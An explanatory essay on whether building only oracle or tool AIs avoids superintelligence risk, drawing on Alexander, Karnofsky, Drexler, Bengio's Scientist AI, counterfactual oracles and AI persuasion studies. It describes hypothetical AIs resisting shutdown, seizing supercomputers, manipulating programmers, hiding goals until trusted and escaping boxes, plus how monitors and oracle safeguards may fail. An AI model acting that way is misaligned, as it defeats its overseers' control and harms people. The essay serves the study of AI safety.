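# Scott Alexander's Superintelligence FAQ and the proposal to build only oracle or tool AIs

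## What the FAQ says, and what it leaves out

A superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human, and the word usually refers to a hypothetical future AI. Some people worry that such a system might pursue a goal at odds with human interests and be clever enough to achieve it. A common proposal for avoiding this danger is to build only AI systems that answer questions or display results, and to leave all actions to people.

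Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* is a popular introduction to the worry about superintelligent AI. Alexander, who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, posted it in September 2016 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. It answers numbered questions that a sceptical layman might ask. Alexander described its explanations as "loosely adapted" from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. An editor has since added a note that the FAQ is several years out of date but still a solid introduction, and in 2023 one commenter called it their go-to for laymen.

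The FAQ has no entry on the question "why not just build an oracle or a tool?" Its entries never use the words "oracle" or "tool", and they don't mention Gwern Branwen, whose essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answers that question at length. A commenter under the FAQ complained that it "doesn't really touch the question of agency at all". Alexander took up the subject later, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of a report by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler. He admitted there that he had read some earlier discussions of tool AI and failed to understand them, perhaps because he had focused too much on oracles. People he showed the review to pointed him to Gwern's essay. He finally asked the question explicitly, "why not just stick to tool AIs?", in *Practically-a-book review* (2022), on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. Some newer introductions give the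 question its own entry, such as If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*

In 2016, Alexander made a handful of arguments about other questions that also bear on the proposal. How strongly they count against it depends on exactly what one proposes to build.

An oracle AI is a system whose only output is answers to questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it similarly. Bostrom's everyday example, according to the chapter summary in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), is the pocket calculator, which already outperforms any human within its narrow domain. A tool AI calculates and displays results for people to use and has no goal of its own. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but the user drives. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, as a self-driving car does when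 it takes a passenger to an address.

"Oracle" describes a system's output, while "tool" means that the system has no goals. An oracle may therefore be a tool, like the calculator, or an agent with goals whose makers have allowed it to act only by answering. Usage also varies. In 2022 Alexander applied "tool AI" to any system that does one specific thing very well, including self-driving cars.

### The superintelligence in the cave

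Alexander comes closest to the oracle proposal in entry 3.2. He has already argued that a hostile superintelligence could overpower humanity by manipulating people or spreading through computer networks. His imagined reader objects that careful researchers could prevent this by disconnecting the AI from the Internet, giving it no speakers, and letting only trained people talk to it, with precautions like those of a laboratory that handles the deadliest viruses.

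Alexander first doubts that humans can judge what level of security would be enough, any more than lions could work out whether humans can make nuclear weapons. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that researchers do achieve adequate security by putting their superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no Internet connection and access only for security experts. The system is now "possibly safe but definitely useless", because they built it to get something like a cure for cancer. If the experts ask for the cure and receive one, the system is no longer isolated, since people will mass-produce a chemical it designed and inject it into millions of patients.

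This prisoner is an oracle in all but name, since conversation is its only output. Its answers are useful only if people act on them, and acting on them gives the system an effect on the world. This is a good argument, but it assumes, without Alexander saying so, that people could not tell a good chemical from a harmful one before the injections began. New drugs go through trials, so a superintelligence would have to design a compound that passes them and does its damage afterwards, which perhaps it could. The assumption is much weaker for answers that are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, which anyone can multiply together.

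The argument also assumes a prisoner with some reason to do harm. Alexander opens this part of the FAQ by supposing that the AI "did feel hostile", and discusses only later why it might. If the system in the cave were a tool with no goal of its own, the chemical could still be wrong, but through error rather than sabotage, and ordinary testing handles error much better.

In entry 3.2, Alexander then supposes that the system sits unused in its cave while other teams build superintelligences of their own. He recalls that only about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, chess engines of the same strength were on everybody's laptop. Twenty teams may keep their systems locked up with trained experts, but if the twenty-first is a little less responsible, the world still ends up with a rogue superintelligence.

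Simple arithmetic supports Alexander. If each of twenty-one teams independently had a 95 per cent chance of being careful enough, there would be about a 34 per cent chance that all of them were. At 99 per cent each, the chance would still be only 81 per cent.

Alexander presents the cancer cure and the twenty-first team together in a few paragraphs, but they are separate arguments, and refuting one does not refute the other. The cancer cure concerns what an oracle's answers can do to the people who use them. The twenty-first team concerns competitors, and it would remain a problem even if somebody proved that oracles are perfectly safe. That argument applies to any precaution that a careless team can skip. It applies even to the morally sound superintelligence that Alexander recommends near the end of the FAQ, unless that system also stops the twenty-first team. His 2022 answer to the question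 about tools makes the same point, that somebody else would build an agent anyway.

### A motive to seize computers

In entry 4.1, Alexander argues that a superintelligence could become hostile without starting out that way. His example is a superintelligence programmed to calculate as many digits of pi as it can within one year. On its present hardware, it can calculate one trillion. It could instead spend a month trying to take control of TaihuLight, the Chinese supercomputer that was the world's fastest in 2016 and that Alexander estimates is two hundred times as fast. Success would let it calculate two hundred trillion digits, and he concludes that this justifies the attempt despite the lost time and "a small chance of failure".

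His figures justify the seizure at much worse odds than that. A machine that spent one month seizing the supercomputer and then ran two hundred times faster for the other eleven would finish the year with about 183 trillion digits. Even if a failed attempt led its operators to switch it off before it had produced anything, the attempt would yield more digits on average as long as its chance of success was better than about one in 183. Controlling every computer in the world would yield even more digits, and controlling human civilisation would yield more still, since people could then build more computers.

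In entry 5.1 Alexander generalises from this. The machine will resist being turned off, because it can't find digits while it is off. He credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with observing that systems with very different final goals would share a few subgoals: to preserve themselves, to keep their goals as they are, and to gain power. These are usually called instrumental goals, meaning goals a system seeks because they help with almost any final goal.

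This passage is the hardest in the FAQ to reconcile with the hope that a system which "only calculates" must be safe. Calculating pi requires no robot arms and produces only digits on a screen, yet the task gives the system a motive to take over machines and then people.

The machine in Alexander's example compares plans, including plans that set the calculation aside for a month, and picks whichever is likely to produce the most digits. That makes it an agent, even though its task sounds harmless. An ordinary program for calculating pi works through the steps of a formula until somebody stops it. It compares no plans and has no use for TaihuLight. The example therefore shows that giving an agent a purely computational task does not turn it into a tool, but not that a system without goals would acquire one by being set to work on pi.

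In entry 4.1, Alexander also distinguishes closed-ended goals from open-ended ones. A closed-ended goal has a clear endpoint, like "find the first one hundred digits of pi". An open-ended goal is to do something as much as possible, like finding as many digits as one can within a year. His warning of disaster, which he attributes to "many computer scientists", is about open-ended goals given to a system that lacks human instincts and other considerations to balance them. An oracle asked for the first hundred digits would gain nothing important from a faster computer, because the job ends at the hundredth digit either way. As stated, the argument doesn't apply to an oracle that receives only closed-ended questions.

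Alexander's version of "cure cancer" is open-ended in three ways, because the system must maximise the amount of cancer cured, the speed of the cure and the probability of success. A researcher could ask something narrower, such as which of a thousand listed compounds binds to a given protein, and much of science consists of questions like that. But the requirement to maximise probability might make even a narrow task open-ended. A system built to maximise the chance that its hundred digits are correct could always gain a little by checking them again on more machines. Alexander does not pursue the point. An oracle's designers could presumably tell it when to stop checking, if they anticipated the problem and got the instruction right.

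### Answers that work on the reader

A superintelligence confined to the cave, away from networks and machinery, could still talk to its guards. In entry 3.1.1, Alexander rejects the picture of AI as a nerd who is brilliant at technology but hopeless with people. He argues that persuasion is a skill, like proving theorems, and that a mind far beyond ours might understand the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiated with. Oratory helped Hitler take over much of a continent, he says, and a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well. He also raises a wilder possibility, that a pattern of buzzes and hums could put listeners into a trance, but concedes that it sounds silly to him.

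Entry 5.4 gives a reason an AI might manipulate its programmer. The programmer, tired of loopholes, tells the system to cure cancer in the way the programmer wants. The system could comply by developing medicines, but it could end cancer faster by manipulating the programmer into wanting a nuclear war and then starting one.

This argument applies to oracles more directly than the cancer cure does, because an answer has its effect when someone reads it, and nobody has to manufacture or inject anything. Short factual answers offer some protection, since a hundred digits of pi leave much less room for rhetoric than a page of strategic advice. To show that manipulation on this scale is possible, Alexander offers only the analogy with gifted humans, and he mostly says "might". He again assumes a system with something to gain. But it may be hard to find out whether an oracle has a hidden goal.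 A long run of honest answers would not settle it because, as he notes in entry 5.2, a system with such a goal could sit quietly and calculate until its handlers trusted it.

All of this is part of what Bostrom and Alexander call the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Alexander never discusses the proposal to build a system with no goals at all. He considers switching a superintelligence off, testing it while it is weak, giving it rules, and telling it to do what people want, but in each case he assumes it already has a goal and asks how people might correct or restrain it. His preferred solution, in entry 5.6, is a superintelligence that shares human morality so thoroughly that giving it commands would hardly make sense: "Just turn it on and let it do its thing." The research problems he lists at the end, such as how a machine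 could learn human values or keep its goals while rewriting its own code, are also about getting goals right.

### The persuasion experiment

Alexander also tested whether essays of this kind change minds. In September 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he asked his readers to read an essay on AI risk and answer questions about it. He said he wanted to know whether any existing essay was better than his before promoting his own. He used the last digit of each reader's birth date to assign them one of five texts: a draft of the FAQ, three introductions to AI risk by other people, and a placebo, which was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation.

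Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports about three thousand participants and an average rise in concern of about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays differed significantly from the placebo but not from one another, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. Sixty per cent of participants already had at least a pretty good familiarity with the debate. When asked whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile, participants' average answer rose from 6.4 to 6.8. Alexander compared whole essays and reported no question about oracles or tools, so the results don't show how much the cave and the pi machine contributed, if anything.

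## The case for building only oracles or tools

Four years before Alexander posted the FAQ, Holden Karnofsky proposed a kind of system with no goals at all, which the FAQ never considers. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to design a "Friendly AI" with goals that would be good for humanity. A reader reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent and hardly tried to justify the assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, soon answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012).

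### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky's model for a tool AI was Google Maps, whose users can change the settings or ignore the suggested route. The program does not act to maximise a utility function (a numerical measure of how much an agent wants each outcome), so it has no reason to trick anybody into taking a particular road. An observer could still fit a utility function to its behaviour, but that is true of any behaviour.

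He then wrote out the difference as two sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** (1) Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D. (2) Summarise the calculation for the user, including A, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that score well.
- **Agent:** (1) Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D. (2) Carry out A.

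The tool has no instruction to make P large in the real world, so Karnofsky thought it was a "category error" to say that such a program wants anything.

As a tool, Alexander's pi machine would only display its plan to seize TaihuLight, along with the likely consequences, instead of carrying it out. Its operator could then choose a different plan. This works only if the machine summarizes its plans well. An operator who reads "run the attached program to get more digits" learns very little about what will happen next.

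Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, because they already do. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its top candidates with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any. If so, a programmer can write the scoring part and leave out the instructions for acting.

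Karnofsky had in mind software whose steps a programmer can point to. Developers of neural networks don't write the scoring step. It forms during training and is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Developers can still choose whether to connect the output to anything, since a language model produces only text until other software acts on it. He was counting on developers being able to withhold the power to act, which is still easy, and to get a faithful account of how the system reached its recommendation, which has become much harder.

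He also insisted that his tool was different from the oracle the institute often discussed. That oracle was either a hostile agent trapped in a box, like the prisoner in the FAQ's cave, or an agent carefully designed to want to help, which would probably be as hard to build as a Friendly AI. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to deceive.

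Karnofsky thought that a general tool could help solve the control problem. Researchers could ask it what an agent with a given utility function would do, and study its reasoning without fearing that it was deliberately misleading them. If they asked about a machine that maximises digits of pi, the tool might predict the attack on the TaihuLight supercomputer before anyone had built the machine. Karnofsky thought such help might make all the earlier theoretical work on Friendliness "moot".

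Karnofsky answered several objections. Some people argued that AI would become powerful by rewriting its own code and would inevitably become an agent along the way. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, yielding a better tool. Others worried that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could take its data as given and recommend collecting more, with reasons. Another objection was that programmers might release an agent in a race for power. He thought that people reckless enough to do that would ignore Friendliness theory too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

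### Drexler's services

Karnofsky imagined one general system running as a tool. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether a single general system is needed. He describes a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task, perhaps far better than any human. The collection as a whole would be generally intelligent because it could develop new services. Some services might be agents, but Drexler treats agents as one class of product among many, not as what drives progress.

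An AI system can have broad knowledge and still perform only a bounded task. In Drexler's example of translation, knowing a great deal about the world helps a system handle a pun or a legal term, but it uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another. Drexler also argues that instrumental goals such as gaining resources don't follow from every goal, and that systems with bounded goals could provide the whole range of services. Alexander makes a similar point when he distinguishes closed-ended from open-ended goals, and Drexler in effect proposes organising all of AI around that distinction.

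Drexler also answers the worry that a superintelligent adviser would manipulate its clients. If developers reward an adviser for how well its clients' affairs turn out, it gains by steering them, honestly or not, towards whatever scores best. If developers instead score each option by how well it would turn out if the client chose it, the adviser gains nothing by persuading anyone and can simply list the options with their costs, benefits and risks. He concedes that competition might still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

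In his 2019 review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander summed up the premise as a question: what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better? A superintelligent Google Translate would catch subtleties that native speakers miss, but it wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to get better at translating. He compared the services to machines. Engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than the human body, which evolved to run, lift and fight.

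Alexander's summary understates how far Drexler expects the automation of AI research to go. Alexander wrote that human researchers would still have to apply the findings of AI research services, and that automating every part of AI research would be nobody's first choice. Drexler expects much more automation, perhaps until AI technology improves itself with very little human work in the central loop. He denies that any single system must rewrite itself for this to happen, and people would guide and monitor the process from outside.

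Alexander considered the part about dangerous agents most important. Drexler accepts that a self-improving agent is possible and, according to Alexander, assumes somebody will eventually build one. Drexler hopes that by then people will have superintelligent services to detect the agent, plan against it and design weapons to fight it. Unlike the FAQ's cave, the services model therefore has an answer to the careless twenty-first team. But as Drexler acknowledges, the same services could help that team build its agent. The defence therefore depends on who has the better services when the agent appears, and on whether attacking is easier than defending.

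### Alexander's doubts

Alexander raised three doubts about the services model. The first concerned tasks that seem to need general intelligence, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, for which there are few past examples to learn from. Humans handle such tasks with common sense, which presumably comes from knowing a little about thousands of subjects "from gardening to ballistics". Drexler agreed that some services would need broad models of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but he didn't think this would make them agents. Alexander asked whether Drexler was right but didn't answer.

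He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. Developers might produce a good general reasoner by letting it practise in simulated worlds, as DeepMind's AlphaGo practised Go by playing against itself. This process resembles the evolution that produced humans, and it might produce agent-like drives in the same way. The developers might see no problem with this, or might not notice that they had built an agent.

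Alexander was still unsure whether agency can be separated from thinking. A person working on a hard problem chooses which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part to tackle first, all in pursuit of a goal. AI systems had so far worked without making such choices, but he didn't know whether that could last, or whether systems that made them would eventually outperform those that didn't. Gwern's essay takes up the same question.

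Despite these doubts, Alexander thought Drexler had seen something important. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of a dangerous agent, would, if built with 2019 technology, study gigabytes of data about earlier attempts to get paperclips and give some plans to a human, who would then make paperclips "10% more effectively". Building the agent that Bostrom feared would take a very different project. All of this now seemed to Alexander "kind of common sense", and it worried him that he hadn't thought of any of it when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014. But people he showed the review to still thought that superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services, and he ended without "much of a conclusion either way".

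Language models have since settled part of his first doubt, largely in Drexler's favour. They acquired broad knowledge by learning to predict text, without first having to pursue goals in the world. But each model is a single general system rather than a collection of narrow ones, and companies quickly began turning these models into agents.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) starts from that turn towards agents. Yoshua Bengio is a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of modern AI. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system is thus meant to be both an oracle and a tool.

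In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how to train such a predictor. They attribute unwanted goals to two features of ordinary training. Language models learn to imitate human text and may pick up human drives from it. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which can teach the models to influence people.

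To avoid the imitation, the team would rewrite the training data. If a web page states that the earth is flat, the system would learn from the record "this author wrote, on this date, that the earth is flat". The team would enter only items such as measurements, proofs and the results of computations as plain facts. During training, the system must assign probabilities to possible explanations of why the author wrote the statement, such as that the earth is flat, that the author was joking or that the author was mistaken. The system would also treat a threat or a plea for survival as human behaviour to explain.

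The target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner should hold after updating some initial beliefs on all the data. The developers would train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. They couldn't choose between two versions by seeing which made better predictions after release, because that would favour a version that made its own predictions come true. They could add the new observations to the data for a later system, though.

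Older proposals for oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, as the researchers in Alexander's cave do. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system inside the box so that it never develops preferences in the first place. Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the honest ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million, but the theorem gives no real values for either. The team argues that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and that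 C is small because nothing in training rewards this. Both claims are plausible, but the inequality is reassuring only to the extent that they hold. The team also states what rewriting the data must achieve, but does not give a finished method for doing it.

A commenter under a summary of the 2025 paper doubted that the line between predictor and agent is so sharp, because a program that grades chess moves becomes a player as soon as somebody plays the move it grades highest. Another commenter defended the approach by imagining a spectrum. At one end, developers train a system for years on a company's share price, and at the other, they score it only on the answers it gives. The closer training is to the share-price end, the more likely it is to produce a dangerous agent. That seems right, and it supports the proposal even if no system is completely free of agency.

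Bengio's team itself concedes that users could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding it the results. It proposes technical, security and legal safeguards against this. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* the team suggests three uses for the system:

- helping human scientists with research, for example in medicine
- checking the actions that AI agents propose, and blocking those that are too likely to cause harm
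- helping researchers to build smarter AI more safely, which recalls what Karnofsky hoped for from his tool

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about forty staff in July 2026 and had not yet decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million in new funding from Canada and Germany. Besides the two papers, LawZero lists among its research a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and a study of whether existing language models can detect tampering with their internal activity. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By late 2026 there was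 no finished system to test, so the case for Scientist AI rested on theory.

### What becomes of agents

Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio all think a system can be extremely good at predicting outcomes without having goals about them. But Karnofsky and Bengio want one system that can answer questions about almost anything, while Drexler would divide that ability among many services. A hidden goal in a general predictor could distort its answers on every subject, whereas a fault in a translation service might only spoil translations. However, Drexler's approach would require somebody to understand how thousands of services behave when people connect them.

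None of the three proposes a world with only oracles and tools. Karnofsky comes closest, since he wanted tools to be the default, but he also expected them to help people test the design of a future agent. Drexler includes agents among his services and expects somebody to build a rogue one. LawZero's first product, a guardrail, is supposed to monitor agents that other companies already sell. It would have to recognise a harmful action before the agent took it, even if the agent understood the situation better.

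## The reply that a system which only answers questions still has to be controlled

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom grants that an oracle would be easy to confine and that people could check some of its answers with little effort. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises several ways he thinks it could still go wrong, only one of which requires anyone to have bad intentions.

An oracle's interpretation of its own rules may change. Suppose its designers forbid it to use any resources outside its own building. What counts as a resource, or as outside, depends on how the system understands the world. As it learns and that understanding changes, it may interpret the same rule as permitting something the designers meant to forbid.

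An oracle rewarded for correct answers also has an incentive to influence its users. It scores better if they ask easy questions, so it may steer them towards questions that are easy but useless. It scores even better if the world becomes simpler, and it could give answers that bring more things under control, which would make them easier to predict. An oracle that works exactly as intended will also answer questions for whoever owns it, including someone who wants to start a war.

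Bostrom objects to tools on different grounds, because a tool has no reward to chase. To be useful on hard problems, a tool must search through a huge number of possible plans, and a powerful enough search will turn up plans that nobody foresaw. He writes that such "creative" plans "come into view" once the software's abilities are high enough. A simple route planner can only suggest roads, but one that modelled people as well as traffic might find that the fastest way across town involves a false bomb warning that clears the motorway. It could list this plan without any motive, because its scoring rule counts only minutes.

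Yudkowsky had made a related point in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, who pictured a program that scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky answered that no program can do that for hard problems, because there are too many actions. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to write a program that could solve any position in twenty. A planner that solved such problems better than people would have to do original research and write its own code, so it would be much less like Google Maps.

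Yudkowsky also doubted that the tool could explain its recommendations. If a chess player asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, its users may not even be able to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers could tell the tool to choose whatever explanation gives users the most accurate beliefs, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on people. One of his readers imagined a patient who asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

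Yudkowsky allowed that Karnofsky's tools might turn out to be the best design, but he claimed that building one safely would take the same specialists and much of the same mathematics as building a Friendly AI. That is a strong reply to Karnofsky's hope that tools would make the earlier work moot. It is much less relevant to whether a tool would be safer than an agent once somebody had built both.

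Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, went further in *Tools want to become agents*. He argued that a good plan makes the best use of its owner's resources, and the most useful resource the owner of a superintelligent tool has is the tool itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan the tool can find is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that has this result as a side effect, or could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

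Commenters objected that a tool with a limited task would finish it and stop. Someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. Others replied that a tool can stop after producing one plan, and that plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. This is right, but a plan on a screen does nothing until somebody carries it out. If the plan is to connect the tool to the Internet and let it run things, the owner can refuse. The danger Armstrong describes arises only where the owner can't tell what the plan will do.

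### A forecast that causes a bank run

An oracle can do damage even with a forecast that turns out to be accurate, because publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose a government asks an oracle how likely a run on a certain bank is this month, and publishes the answer. If the answer is 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance really is 99 per cent.

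Suppose also that the designers reward the oracle for a low squared error, a standard way to score forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and the error is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. For a forecast p that makes itself true, the expected error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected error is 0.09 at 10 per cent and 0.0099 at 99 per cent. An oracle that accounts for the effect of its own answer and minimises expected error will therefore answer 99 per cent and ruin the bank. It does this without lying or malice, and its record afterwards looks excellent.

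Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a repair that they call the counterfactual oracle. Each time the oracle answers, a random event decides, with some small probability, whether to hide the answer. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores it. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. In symbols, the reward is

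R = I × S

where S is the score for accuracy and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle can earn something only in cases where its answer influences nobody, so its best policy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads it.

Suppose the chance of a run is 10 per cent when the government announces nothing. A hidden answer q has an expected error of (q − 0.1)² + 0.09. This error is 0.09 for an answer of 10 per cent and about 0.88 for an answer of 99 per cent, so the oracle answers 10 per cent. The government publishes that answer, and the depositors stay calm.

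The design is meant to work even if the oracle is hostile. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle has unlimited intelligence, is strongly motivated to escape, and knows a message that would persuade its users to release it. Sending that message gains the oracle nothing, because it will have shut down with a reward of zero by the time anyone reads the message.

They also trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned to predict profits as they would be without a forecast, and its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. Users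 learn what would have happened without the forecast, and must work out for themselves how publishing it will change the result.

The method has other drawbacks. It suits only questions that an automatic system can score. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. The users must also go without the hidden answer rather than ask a second oracle, because the first could foresee that they would ask and predict a world in which people read the second one's reply.

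The scoring system must also withstand tampering, and a commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* asked how anyone would secure it against a superintelligence. A deeper problem is that a reward scheme doesn't determine which goals a system learns. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that training makes them blind to the consequences of their predictions, and nobody yet knows how to make that likely. Doing without rewards might help. Armstrong (2019) found in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the counterfactual approach also works for a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence and has no utility function.

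Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its makers believe to be harmless. A yes or no is unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything. But people always read the answer, and a single number is enough to cause the bank run, so this design does not prevent it. The design is also hard to scale up, because two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer might cooperate to produce halves that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

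Armstrong nonetheless thought oracles worth having. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (2013), he called them "not particularly safe" but "strictly safer than general AIs", because their makers can add many further precautions.

### The planner for imaginary situations

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, examined this dispute most closely in a conversation that Alexander retold on his blog in 2022. They discussed whether an AI could do something drastic enough to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. Their example was designing tiny machines that would melt the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

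Ngo proposed a planner that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. Its makers would give it situations that don't exist. In Alexander's version, someone might ask it how to defeat Voldemort and then how to end world hunger, and it would treat the two as the same kind of puzzle. It could reason about how to achieve goals without trying to achieve any in the real world.

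Yudkowsky agreed that a planner that cared only about imaginary problems was conceivable and would be somewhat less dangerous. He doubted that training would produce one, because a system trained on imaginary problems might come to care about real ones too. If somebody described the real world to the planner as another imaginary situation, it would produce the same plans as a dangerous agent, without any change inside it. He said the danger came from "the structure of planning" and not from some inner property of caring about reality. Somebody pointed out that the planner only describes plans while the agent carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but replied that a single "line of outer shell command" separates such a planner from "a Big Scary Thing", meaning that a programmer could connect its output to the world with one instruction.

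Ngo suggested keeping only the broad outline of each plan, hoping this would preserve the helpful part and lose the harmful part. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep just the Good Part.

Alexander imagined a perfect text predictor. Its users could give it the opening of a paper that solves the alignment problem, and it would write the rest correctly. But they could also ask it to continue an account of what a malevolent superintelligence did in the present situation, and it would get every step right. So it must contain an accurate model of such an agent, and it would become that agent if something connected the model to its output. Drexler's case for tools had convinced Alexander when he first read it, but he wrote that Yudkowsky's argument had "unconvinced" him.

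A system that is one line away from being an agent poses a serious risk if someone wants to write that line, but it doesn't follow that the system will write it. Alexander conceded this, and thought the situation "less bad" than many others because the predictor isn't trying to become anything. He still feared that developers who keep adjusting a system towards higher reward might accidentally turn it into an agent, if the agent inside scored better than the predictor around it. This concern about training applies more to systems that learn from the results of their answers than to one like Scientist AI, whose designers want to avoid such learning.

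A commenter in an online discussion of Scientist AI partly answered Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to bring something about, and will change them if people plan to respond differently. An oracle selects its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how people respond. People who act on the answers still change the world, but nobody chose the answers to cause those changes.

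This gives a useful test, which is whether the answer would change if its readers were going to react differently. The accuracy-seeking oracle in the bank example fails, since it says 99 per cent only because of what depositors will do, while the counterfactual oracle passes. The commenter set self-fulfilling forecasts aside and admitted that asking for plans brings some agency back. Another participant asked about users who request code for a robot and install it unread. An honest answer to "which plan would work best?" is selected for its effects, because the question is about effects. The counter-reply therefore works much better for factual questions than for Ngo's planner.

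### Whether text alone can move people

Much of this assumes that a system could achieve its goals by persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well current models persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised donations to Save the Children by about 7 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21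 pence.

The models seem to have won by writing more and replying faster. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

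In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler method and got a very different result. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

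Other writers doubt that success in experiments carries over to politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is the hard part, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites an American campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters answered its chatbot. These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will swing elections, but poor reasons to trust an oracle, because an oracle already has the attention of anyone who asks it a question.

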